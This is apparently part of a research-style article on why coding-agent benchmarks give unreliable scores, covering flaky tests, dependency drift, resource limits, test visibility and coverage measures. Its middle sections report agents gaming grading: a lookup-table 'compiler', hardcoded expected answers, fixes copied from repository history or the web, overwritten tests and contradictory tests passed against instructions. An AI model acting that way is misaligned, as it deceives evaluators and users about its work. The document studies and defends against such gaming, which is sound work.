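Other tests draw random inputs without fixing the seed, the number from which a program computes its random sequence. *Do Automatic Test Generation Tools Generate Flaky Tests?* (2023) also lists tests that assume a fixed order for an unordered collection, such as a set. A test that depends on the clock can also fail, for example if it creates an order just before midnight and looks for "today's orders" just after. A test that contacts a server fails when the server is down or the network is busy.

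Automatically generated tests may need particular care, since newer benchmarks such as ProgramBench rely on them. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) describes a study of more than 6,000 Java and Python projects in which test generators produced flaky tests more often than developers did. Randomness and unspecified behaviour were frequent causes.

A changed dependency, by contrast, can make a test fail on every run until somebody repairs the environment. This happens, for example, when the harness installs the newest version of a library and that version has dropped a function the code needs. Researchers call this drift. It looks like flakiness if the test passed in March and failed in September, but repeating the September run produces the same failure.

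### Why end-to-end tests suffer most

End-to-end tests depend on more things that can vary between runs, such as servers, databases, browsers and the network. Listfield (2017), in *Where do our flaky tests come from?*, examined about 4.2 million tests at Google over one week. Of the tests engineers had labelled small, 0.5% were flaky, compared with 1.6% of medium tests and 14% of large ones.

Tests that control a browser with the tool WebDriver had flakiness rates of about 10% when written in Java and 19% when written in Python. Listfield found that a test's size, measured by its memory use or the size of its program file, predicted flakiness better than the tool did. Writing smaller tests would therefore probably help more than switching to another browser tool.

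Timing can determine whether a browser test passes, because a page keeps changing after a click. *WEFix* (2024) recorded these changes in 367 tests from seven projects. On average, after 65.7% of the commands, the page was still changing when the next command ran. Most of these cases don't cause a failure, because the change doesn't affect the element that the script needs. Waiting for the last change would take about 0.56 seconds per command, or 17 seconds for a script with 30 commands.

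The causes are also hard to find afterwards. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined the test code and the automated test system's logs for 86 flaky browser tests, and could identify a cause for only 36.

### Retries trade one error for the other

Suppose a task has 200 tests, each of which fails spuriously once in 1,000 runs. A correct patch passes only if all 200 tests pass, which happens with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. The harness therefore rejects correct code about 18% of the time, even though each test looks very reliable.

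The usual remedy is to rerun the tests. If the harness runs the whole suite up to three times and accepts the patch after any successful run, it rejects a correct patch only when all three runs fail, which has a probability of 0.18³, or about 0.6%.

Now suppose that a wrong patch contains a race condition that makes a test fail half the time, and that nothing else fails. A single run catches it with a probability of 50%. With three attempts, the patch escapes unless it fails every time, so it passes with a probability of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Stricter rules have the opposite effect:

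| Rule | Correct patch rejected | Wrong patch accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 18.1% | 50% |
| At least one of three runs passes | 0.6% | 87.5% |
| At least two of three runs pass | 8.7% | 50% |
| All three runs pass | 45.1% | 12.5% |

No rule makes both errors small, but more stable tests can reduce one without increasing the other. If each test failed on correct code only once in 100,000 runs, the strictest rule would reject 0.6% of correct patches and still accept only 12.5% of wrong ones. The harness could then use repeated runs to catch bad code.

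Engineers at Google can mark a test as flaky, so that the system reports a failure only if it fails three times in a row. Rerunning single tests is even more lenient than rerunning the suite. In the example, it would reject a correct patch about once in five million runs, while the wrong patch would pass 87.5% of the time. These figures assume that runs are independent. If a machine is overloaded, a retry a minute later is likely to fail for the same reason, so retries prevent fewer rejections of correct patches than calculated.

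Some flaky results come from real bugs. In the comments under Google's *Where do our flaky tests come from?*, Listfield mentions data from one team there. When a stable test became flaky and the team could trace this to a particular code change, the cause was a bug in the product one time in six.

### What reruns of coding benchmarks found

In 2024, OpenAI named unreliable environments as one of three main problems with the original SWE-bench. The environments were sometimes so hard to set up that tests failed regardless of the solution. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators responded with a new harness that uses containers, which are isolated systems started from Docker images.

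Containers did not solve the problem for everyone. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified*, a description of its own evaluation, that it uses 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its infrastructure. Typically, the tests need network access or the dependencies don't fit the project's version. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic fixed the problems and used all 500 for later releases.

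Leaving out the 16 tasks barely changes most scores. GPT-5 Mini's result on a public leaderboard would fall from 59.9% to 59.8%. The largest possible difference is 3.2 percentage points, for a model that solves all the other tasks but none of these 16. Epoch AI considers such a result unlikely because at least one model run has solved 11 of them.

A harness that a team writes itself can be much less accurate. The evaluator in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) initially rejected the reference solutions to 23 of 50 SWE-bench tasks on every run. In seven cases, the test runner generated test names that didn't match SWE-bench's lists. One test hung because it had no internet access. This harness would have counted all 23 tasks as failures by the model.

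To measure flakiness, researchers have to grade the same patch several times. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) regraded the patches from 1,929 archived evaluations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself and uses SWE-bench scores to compare its versions. They graded each patch three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of a processor. Only two patches passed some runs and failed others, both on the same task from the documentation tool Sphinx.

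This is far fewer than the worked example would predict. If every test failed once in 1,000 runs, a correct patch for a task with 52 tests (typical for SWE-bench) would get mixed verdicts in about 14% of such three-run checks. The tests in Verified evidently fail at random much less often, at least for the three projects these patches came from. The result is weak evidence about end-to-end benchmarks.

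Drift was more common. On 23 patches, all six new runs agreed with each other but not with the archived verdict:

- Seven changed because somebody had since revised the list of required tests.
- Nine belonged to tasks whose tests fetch a web address, which the new runs couldn't reach because they had no network.
- Seven, on one Django task, remain unexplained and did not recur on a second machine.

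Rebuilding the images changed another 16 verdicts, or 0.83%. None of these changes affected which version of the agent came out best, but that version led by 13 tasks out of 200, a much larger gap than many on leaderboards.

Rerunning the tests on a fixed patch is different from rerunning the agent, which usually writes a different patch each time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their agent configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If the tests are as steady as Ding and colleagues found, most of that variation must come from the agents, and rerunning the tests on each patch won't reduce it.

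### Memory, processor time and the score

Whether a test's timing assumptions hold can depend on the hardware. Silva, Gruber and colleagues ran the test suites of 52 projects 300 times in each of many resource configurations for *The Effects of Computational Resources on Flaky Tests* (2023). The failure rate of 46.5% of the flaky tests depended on the available resources, and processor time mattered most.

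One of these tests starts a small JavaScript program inside a Java application. It failed 2 times out of 300 with four processors and 16 GiB of memory, 80 times with a tenth of a processor, and 18 times with four processors but only 0.5 GiB of memory. Cutting the processor time is therefore an easy way to expose flaky tests before a benchmark's release. It won't find them all, and on the Darwin Gödel Machine's patches it revealed no flaky verdicts beyond the two already visible.

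Resources matter more when they also limit the agent. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic describes tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that agents solve at a command line. Each task specifies the memory and processor time it needs. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount but killed it the moment it used more, so even a brief spike in memory could end an attempt. The official leaderboard used a more lenient system.

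Anthropic then compared six settings, from these strict limits to no limits at all, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks:

| Resources | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as stated | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to 3 times as much | 2.1% | No significant change |
| Unlimited | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

The first increase removed many crashes but hardly affected the score, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond three times the stated amount, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can't explain all of the gain. The extra memory also let agents use approaches that had been impossible before. In the task `bn-fit-modify`, some models start by installing several large data-science libraries, which exhausts the memory under tight limits, while others write the mathematics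 themselves and need very little memory.

Tight resource limits therefore favour agents that use few resources, while loose limits favour agents that make good use of plentiful ones. Both abilities are reasonable to measure, but readers can't tell which one a score reflects unless the developer publishes the limits. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, providing five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the configurations are known to match.

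Time limits can have larger effects. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that more than half of failed attempts on a repaired version of Terminal-Bench ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's agent software, Codex, than with an alternative called Terminus-2. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared, so Terminus-2 had scored lower mainly because it was slower.

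### Pinned images and closed networks

The first step towards repeatable grading is to store the finished image instead of rebuilding it from instructions. Epoch AI points out that SWE-bench's build instructions generally don't fix the versions of dependencies. A typical Django task asks for `asgiref >= 3.3.2`, so the result depends on which versions exist on the day of the build. Epoch AI published images for 2,290 of the 2,294 tasks and could not build the other four. It reduced the total size from 684 GiB for the original images to 67 GiB by storing shared parts only once.

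A benchmark should identify each container image by its digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents, because a label such as "latest" can later point to a different image. Pinned images take up storage, and their software becomes outdated. Some SWE-bench tasks date from 2015 and run on Python 3.5, which few developers still use.

Even with a pinned image, results can change if the task downloads something while it runs. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had pinned images but allowed internet access, and the announcement of version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) lists nine tasks that broke because something outside the image had changed. Buchanan and colleagues count 12. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that large evaluations can also exceed the download limits of package servers.

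Cutting off the network removes these problems and stops agents from looking up the solution. But it also makes the task less realistic, since developers install packages all the time, and it can make correct patches fail. When Ding and colleagues used SWE-Bench Pro's offline option, one Go task failed even with its reference solution because the tests needed to download a module.

Storing only the packages that the reference solution needs is an incomplete repair, because another correct patch may need different ones. Ding and colleagues rebuilt such a store for 11 Go tasks chosen because their reference solutions change a dependency. All 11 reference solutions passed. Of 15 other patches that the official grader had accepted, six failed. On one task, three models had each added a version of the `semver` library that the reference solution doesn't use. All six patches passed once the store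 included their dependencies.

The team picked these tasks to provoke the problem, so six out of 15 is not a general error rate. In a broader sample, the offline option rejected none of the 59 accepted Go patches it could have affected, though the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. Benchmark designers would do well to try an offline harness on several accepted patches as well as the reference solution.

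### Seeds, clocks and leftover state

Fixing the random seed makes a test use the same random inputs every time, and a simulated clock lets it run at the same date and hour. Both can hide faults. A test with a fixed seed never tries the inputs that another seed would produce, and one that always runs on 3 March won't reveal that the program fails on 29 February. A fuzz test can avoid the first problem by using many seeds and recording each one, so that anyone can repeat a failure. Fixing the seed also doesn't control the order in which threads run, so race conditions remain, and it doesn't guarantee identical rounding on different processors.

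Starting every attempt in a fresh container keeps leftover files, database records and background programs from affecting the next attempt. Within a suite, resetting shared state before each test stops results from depending on the order in which the tests run. Resetting takes time, especially if each test has to start a database, and a suite that always starts clean may pass a program that works only on its first launch.

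The final tests should also run in a container the agent has never used. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) recommends this because agents that can't download a dependency sometimes forge one. The harness then has to carry over everything the solution legitimately needs, or it will reject correct work.

### Setting the limits

Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task's container a certain amount of resources and setting a higher limit at which the system kills the container. The gap between the two allows for brief spikes in use. It should be narrow enough that scores at the two levels don't differ by more than chance. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, that meant a limit of three times the stated amount. Higher limits cost more and may make the tasks easier.

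Buchanan and colleagues instead base limits on what the reference solution and tests use. Where a limit was too tight, they aim for at least 1.5 times that amount. This is simpler to check, but a correct solution that needs twice as much memory as the reference can still fail. Terminal-Bench 4.0 used Anthropic's method and gave every task eight hours. The strongest models then rarely or never ran out of time.

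### Rerunning the reference solution

If a reference solution fails, the environment is broken, and nobody has to judge the agent's code to find that out. Buchanan and colleagues found that running reference solutions detected drift more reliably than asking language models to inspect the tasks, because the cheaper models they tried often disagreed about which tasks had drifted.

One run is not enough to detect flaky tests. *SWE-Bench++* (2025), a system that generates benchmark tasks, builds each environment three times, then runs the reference solution three times in separate containers. It keeps the task only if the results are identical. This catches severe flakiness but misses much of the milder kind. A suite that fails spuriously in 18% of runs, like the one in the worked example, passes all three runs 55% of the time.

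Wang and colleagues used 20 runs to filter out flaky tests. Twenty runs would almost always expose that suite, but they would have only a 2% chance of exposing a single test that fails once in 1,000 runs. *FlakyGuard* (2025), which describes a tool for repairing flaky tests at Uber, ran each test 1,000 times to get a failure. Even 1,000 runs would miss a test that fails once in 1,000 runs more than a third of the time, and for 500 tasks they would add up to half a million runs of the reference solutions.

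### Repair or quarantine

Some flaky tests are easy to fix once somebody understands them. In one SWE-bench Multilingual task, the tests could hang because a thread waited in an empty loop, which kept the processor busy and starved the other threads. The Laguna team made the loop yield to other threads.

If nobody can find the cause, the remaining option is to quarantine the test, so that it still runs but no longer affects the verdict. Google does this automatically when a test becomes too flaky, although Micco warns that it can hide a real race condition. The loss can be greater in a benchmark, because the median SWE-bench task has only one fail-to-pass test, and quarantining that test means dropping the task.

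Repairs also make old scores hard to compare with new ones. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions by how much work a change requires. A new first number means the agents must attempt the tasks again, for example because more memory is available. A new second number means only the tests have changed, so the maintainers can regrade the stored solutions. If only the third number changes, the old results still count.

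## What happens when agents can see or reach the tests?

Even when grading is repeatable, an agent's access to files, commands and often the web can affect its score in three ways. The agent may see test results while it works, and so write code to pass the tests instead of to meet the specification. It may find the answer, such as a copy of the reference solution. Or it may be able to change the tests or the software that reads their results.

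CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls finding the answer "solution contamination". Its term "grader gaming" covers both code written only to satisfy the tests and interference with the grader. (A model may also remember a solution from its training, which no restriction on access can prevent.)

### Features that work only separately

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much visible tests overstate the quality of an agent's work. In each of 30 tasks, the agent builds a whole program, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run visible tests that each check one feature, as often as it likes. Held-out tests, which the agent never sees, check combinations of the same features. For a database, the visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately,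 while a held-out test does both in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and a reference solution passes both sets of tests.

The main measure is the gap between pass rates on the visible and held-out tests. Nearly all agents scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of 43 to 48 percentage points. Weaker models tended to have larger gaps, but even the strongest models had some gap.

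Longer programs had larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. The 90th percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length. But length explains only about a fifth of the variation, since some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways.

The most extreme example is a C compiler by OpenAI's agent Codex. Codex compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up each program in the table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the software directing the search kept the version with the higher visible score.

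Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out test scores "reward hacking", which is too broad. They found deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the parts didn't work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests. Combining features is also harder than building each one separately, so some gap would probably appear even if the agent had never seen a test. *SpecBench* has no comparison runs without visible tests, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from seeing them.

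Adding combined tests to the visible set reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points for the SQL database but increased it by 25 points for the C compiler.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision. Its developers had checked it against a large public suite of valid C programs. It scored 97.8% on *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% on the held-out ones, mainly because it failed to reject invalid programs. This 14.5-point difference probably understates the gap on tests that were new to the compiler, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the same public suite. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about 66% of the rest, which would make the gap about 31 points.

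### A working demo without a working library

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) compares agents with and without access to test results. The agents received a data table written for the web framework React and had to produce the same table as a reusable library for another framework, Angular. A library has no page of its own, so 222 browser tests ran against a demo application that was supposed to use the library.

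Two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, each made three attempts under three conditions. In two of the conditions, the agent could run the tests but saw only their names and whether they passed. In one of those two, the instructions also described the tests as a development aid and not the goal.

| Access to test results | Claude's scores (of 222) | GPT's scores (of 222) | Runs with unused or missing library code |
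|---|---|---|---|
| None | 165, 177, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Yes, described as an aid | 222, 222, 222 | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Yes, without that description | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 221, 222 | 5 of 6 |

Without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. They scored almost perfectly with access, except for one agent that never ran the tests and scored 161. But in seven of the 12 runs with access, the agent had put some of the tested behaviour, such as sorting or selecting rows, directly into the demo, and the library's own code for it was unused or missing. One run that scored 221 contained no library, only a single-file demo of 1,758 lines.

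To confirm that library code was unused, Ma and colleagues replaced it with code that does nothing and reran the tests. In one of GPT's runs, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed. The same change to a library that its demo did use made 12 of the 29 fail.

Ma and colleagues don't consider this cheating, because the agents couldn't read the tests and a correct library would have passed them all. The passing result is still a false positive, because the user asked for a library and would have to throw the demo away.

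The first row of the table is less informative than it looks. Agents without access built no demo, so they could only put the behaviour in the library, and the researchers wrote a demo for each library themselves. This suggests that graders could fix the problem by supplying the demo. But each agent had organised its library differently, so every demo needed its own adapter. A benchmark could avoid that by prescribing the library's interface, but this would leave the agent fewer design decisions.

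With 18 runs on one task, the study shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

### When the visible tests are wrong

Visible tests can do more harm if they contradict the specification. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such conflicts in *ImpossibleBench*, for example by changing a test's expected answer from 2 to 3. They told agents to follow the specification and to stop and report any faulty test, so an agent could pass only by breaking the instructions. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer, but only 2.9% of similar tasks based on short programming problems.

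Letting agents submit several times and see which tests had failed increased both honest and dishonest passes. The average pass rate rose from 80% to 83% on normal SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on tasks with contradictory tests. When agents could abandon the task and ask for human help, GPT-5's pass rate on the contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9%, but the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

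Accidental conflicts have a similar effect. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three coding agents on 154 programming problems, nine of which had tests that rejected some valid answers. On those nine, the agents wrote the expected answers into their code in nine of 27 attempts, compared with four of 435 attempts on the others. If an agent can see an overspecified test, the test may therefore pass a wrong solution (a false positive) instead of failing a correct one (a false negative).

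### Answers within reach

KernelBench once left the reference implementation's results in GPU memory, where a submitted kernel could return them without doing the calculation. Zhu and colleagues recommend clearing all data from earlier runs and keeping the correct answers where the agent's code can't reach them.

Benchmarks built from public projects have a more general problem, because the real fix already exists. Some environments for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, contained the project's full history, including the change that fixed the bug. According to VentureBeat, the data company Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each copied the fix from that history in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, while most other models ignored it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis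 dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June 2026 because of such copying.

Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured the effect on scores for Cursor, a company that makes coding software. A model reviewed 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix, mostly from the web. Jain then removed the history and restricted the network:

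| Model | Open environment | Restricted environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The share of copied solutions, 63% for Opus 4.8, is a poor estimate of how much a score is inflated. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's original score, but closing the routes lowered that score by only 14 points, so the model could evidently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, even though Datacurve had caught it copying.

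Copying rates also vary greatly between evaluations. CAISI found successful cheating in only 0.1% of its own SWE-bench Verified logs, and it describes this figure as a lower bound.

### Tests that the agent can change

SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but agents could still overwrite them. Zhu and colleagues concluded that an agent could score 100% without solving a single task. This finding doesn't show how often agents did so.

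An agent that changes the tests may still have written correct code. In *EvilGenie*, Google's Gemini deleted the test script in several runs, apparently to tidy up, although its solutions were correct. It also altered the script once, but its code passed the original version. A harness that fails every run with a changed test file would reject this correct code. Restoring the original tests before grading avoids the problem.

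### Separating the agent from the grader

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* recommends a stricter fix: grading in a fresh container. In Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), the harness extracts only the code changes the agent has committed and applies them in such a container, so nothing else the agent did to its environment carries over. As in SWE-bench, a required test missing from the results counts as a failure.

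After this revision, the top models stayed in the same order and most scores moved by only a few points, although one rose by 9.1. This suggests that tampering had not inflated the old scores much, but the revision also repaired dependencies and removed flaky tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tampering.

Grading in a fresh container doesn't protect against a table of memorised answers, because the table is part of the submitted code. It also doesn't reveal how the agent found a solution. Keeping the answer out of reach requires changes to the environment the agent works in.

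Cursor and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) both replace the project's history with a single starting version and restore the original only for grading. Epoch AI deletes only the history after the issue was reported, so the agent can still look up why somebody wrote a line of code. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes blocking network access to a list of GitHub addresses and warns that stronger models may find other routes. Cursor blocks everything except approved package servers, which is safer because it doesn't require listing every site that might hold the answer.

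### Reviewing what the agent did

A trajectory, the record of an agent's actions, can reveal copying that the final code doesn't. CAISI has models review trajectories against a list of known kinds of cheating, because people couldn't read them all.

These reviewers work better on short tasks. In *ImpossibleBench*, they detected 86–89% of the cheating on short programming problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two model reviewers each agreed with human labels in 19 of 25 cases (76%). The researchers had chosen mostly difficult cases, so the reviewers' usual accuracy is probably higher.

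Asking the agent whether it cheated is an easy addition to testing. *Truthgate* (2026) found that three Claude 5.5 models admitted every cheat when asked but almost never volunteered this. One-sentence notices also reduced one model's cheating by 64–95%, with no measurable loss of honest passes. These results come from short programming problems with impossible tests, where cheating is easy to identify.

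### Are visible tests more realistic?

Developers can usually see and run a project's tests, which Zhong and colleagues give as a reason for showing them to agents. Hiding the tests in *ImpossibleBench* reduced passes on impossible tasks to almost zero, partly because an agent is unlikely to satisfy a contradictory test it has never seen. But it also lowered scores on the normal tasks. Visible tests help agents find their mistakes and can supply details that an issue leaves out, such as the exact wording of an error message. Making the tests read-only restored scores on the normal tasks and stopped agents from changing the tests, but agents could still write code that recognised particular tests.

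Whether agents should see everything developers can see also depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Jain points out that searching a project's history can be a legitimate part of the job. Doing so becomes a problem if readers take the score as evidence that the model can fix a bug nobody has fixed before.

A benchmark can show the agent some tests and hold back others. The agent can use the visible tests as developers normally do, and the held-out tests check whether the code also works in cases the agent couldn't tailor it to. This is fair only if the held-out tests require nothing beyond the specification.

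The choice of held-out tests also affects what they catch. Gabor and colleagues set aside a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Across the 145 problems with sound tests, nine submissions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Four of these were honest attempts that missed an edge case or ran too slowly, so failing a held-out test, though good evidence that the code is wrong, is poor evidence of cheating. Three incomplete solutions passed both sets, because tests drawn at random from one suite miss whatever the whole suite misses. *SpecBench*'s held-out tests find more because they check something different from the visible ones.

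Held-out tests also lose their value if the agent learns the results. The agents in *Building to the Test* never saw the test code, but they used the test names and pass/fail results to build a demo around the tests.

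## Do coverage and mutation scores show that a test suite is good enough?

Holding tests back helps only if the suite is good, so benchmark designers need a way to judge a suite before grading agents with it. Two common measures are coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, and the mutation score, the share of deliberately injected faults that the tests detect.

### What coverage can show

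Line coverage is the share of executable lines that run during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the tests exercise. Suppose a shop's code takes 10% off orders over $100 and otherwise leaves the total unchanged. A single test with a $120 order runs every line, so line coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is only 50% because no test uses an order of $100 or less, so a patch that discounts every order would also pass.

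A stricter measure, modified condition coverage, requires tests for every combination of conditions within a decision. If the discount also requires membership, the decision has two conditions and needs four tests. In general, n conditions need 2ⁿ tests. The US aviation standard DO-178B requires a closely related measure for the most critical aircraft software.

Cyclomatic complexity describes the code, not the tests. For a single function, it is usually the number of decisions plus one, which is the number of independent paths through the function. The discount code has a complexity of 2. A function with a complexity of 15 and only one test is probably under-tested, but the number doesn't show whether any test is good.

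All three measures can look perfect for a suite that misses an obvious fault. For example, the function `average(xs)` returns `sum(xs)/len(xs)`, and its only test asserts that the average of [4] is 4. The function has one line and no decisions, so the test reaches 100% line and branch coverage, and the complexity of 1 suggests that one test is enough. But an empty list makes the function divide by zero and crash.

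Coverage misses this fault because the fault is missing code, which has no lines to report as unexecuted. A benchmark can partly remedy this by also measuring coverage on the reference solution. If the specification says that an empty list has an average of 0, the reference solution might handle that case on a separate line. A test with the input [4] never runs that line, so the coverage report shows the gap. This doesn't work if the reference solution handles the empty list on a line that the test runs anyway.

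Coverage also doesn't depend on whether a test checks anything. A test that calls `average([4])` and ignores the result has the same coverage as one that compares the result with 4. According to *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), Zhang and Mesbah found that the number of assertions in a Java test suite correlated strongly with its ability to detect faults.

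### Does higher coverage find more faults?

The best-known evidence against coverage is in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* by Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014). They drew 31,000 random suites from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs, in fixed sizes such as 3, 10, 30 and 100 tests. Then they measured each suite's coverage and the share of injected faults it caught.

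Across suites of all sizes, coverage and fault detection rose together, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. (A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the suites by coverage gives the same order as ranking them by fault detection.) But larger suites run more code and also catch more faults, so size alone could produce this pattern. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always fell. For the date library Joda Time, it dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, it stayed between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than line coverage did.

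Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage can reveal under-tested code but that high coverage doesn't show that a suite is effective. They suggested the mutation score as a possible substitute, but their experiment couldn't support this because they had defined effectiveness using injected faults, which the mutation score is also based on.

Gopinath and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion at the same conference. In *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), they argue that developers usually have to judge a single suite rather than compare several for the same program. They therefore compared the existing suites of about 250 Java projects, and found that line coverage best predicted how many injected faults a suite caught. Their study is closer to a benchmark designer's situation, since each task has one suite. Adding suite size didn't improve the prediction,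 but Inozemtseva and Holmes point out that size and coverage are so closely related that a statistical model can't easily separate them.

Six years later, Gopinath and Holmes joined six other researchers to resolve the disagreement in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). They object to holding size constant at all. Developers don't set out to write exactly 30 tests, and what counts as one test is arbitrary, since ten checks can go in one test or in ten. Size and coverage also rise together, so holding size constant removes much of the variation in coverage and necessarily weakens the correlation between coverage and fault detection.

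Their most technical objection concerns studies of single real bugs, which a suite either detects or doesn't. The correlation between a yes-or-no outcome and a percentage can't reach 1. The maximum is about 0.8 if half of the suites detect the bug, and 0.58 if 90% do. In one example, 23 of 6,068 tests expose the bug, so a suite made of a random tenth of the tests has a 91% chance of including at least one of the 23. Because nearly every suite detects the bug, even a perfect measure of quality would seem to predict little. This objection applies mainly to a later study of real bugs by Papadakis and colleagues. It applies less to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who correlated two percentages.

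Chen and colleagues then built suites as a developer might, adding a test only if it covered new code or caught a new injected fault. Across 231 real bugs, both methods beat random selections of the same size. Until the suites reached full coverage, choosing tests by coverage worked at least as well as choosing them by injected faults. After that, no test could add coverage, and the best strategy was to switch to injected faults. The researchers also started with suites that detected a bug and removed some of the tests. Many of the smaller suites no longer detected the bug when the removals preserved coverage, but most still did when the removals preserved the mutation score.

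Evidence from user-reported bugs is less encouraging. A study of 100 Java projects by Kochhar and colleagues, summarised in *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026), found no significant correlation between coverage and bugs found after release.

Most of these studies used tests written by people, but newer benchmarks often have language models write them. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, collected 101,123 tests from 11 models, written for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models wrote their tests from the corrected code, those with higher average branch coverage also caught more of the real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. The mutation score did equally well. Among suites from a single model, however, the correlations were usually below 0.2. The two scores can therefore help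 a designer choose a model to write the tests, but they reveal little about which of its suites are good. (The comparison between models rests on only 13 data points.)

When the models saw the buggy code instead, coverage stopped being informative. One Java method was supposed to compare the contents of two pieces of text, but it treated identical text as different if it was stored in two different types of object. A model given this code wrote a test that required the wrong answer. The test raised coverage because it ran the faulty line, but a correct fix would fail it. Benchmark tests generated from a reference solution have the same weakness if the reference is wrong.

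### Injecting faults to test the tests

Mutation analysis, which Du and colleagues used on KernelBench's check, measures whether tests detect a fault, not just whether they run the faulty line. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace the idea to Richard Lipton's 1971 student paper. A tool makes many copies of a correct program, called mutants, each with one small change. It runs the test suite on every mutant, and a mutant counts as "killed" if at least one test gives a different result than it did on the original program.

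Here are four mutants of the `average` function, with the answers they return:

| Injected change | Average of [4] (correct: 4) | Average of [1, 2] (correct: 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply instead of dividing | 4, missed | 6, caught |
| Subtract instead of dividing | 3, caught | 1, caught |
| Round the result down | 4, missed | 1, caught |
| Use the largest number instead of the sum | 4, missed | 1, caught |

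The test with input [4] has full coverage but catches only one mutant in four, a mutation score of 25%. Adding a test with input [1, 2] raises the score to 100% without changing the coverage. Coverage shows only that a line ran. To catch a mutant, a test must run the altered line with an input that makes the change affect the result, and check that result with an assertion.

Both tests together still miss the empty list. The mutation score doesn't reveal this gap because each mutant alters existing code, and `average` has no code for that case. A perfect mutation score on four mutants shows only that the tests catch those four.

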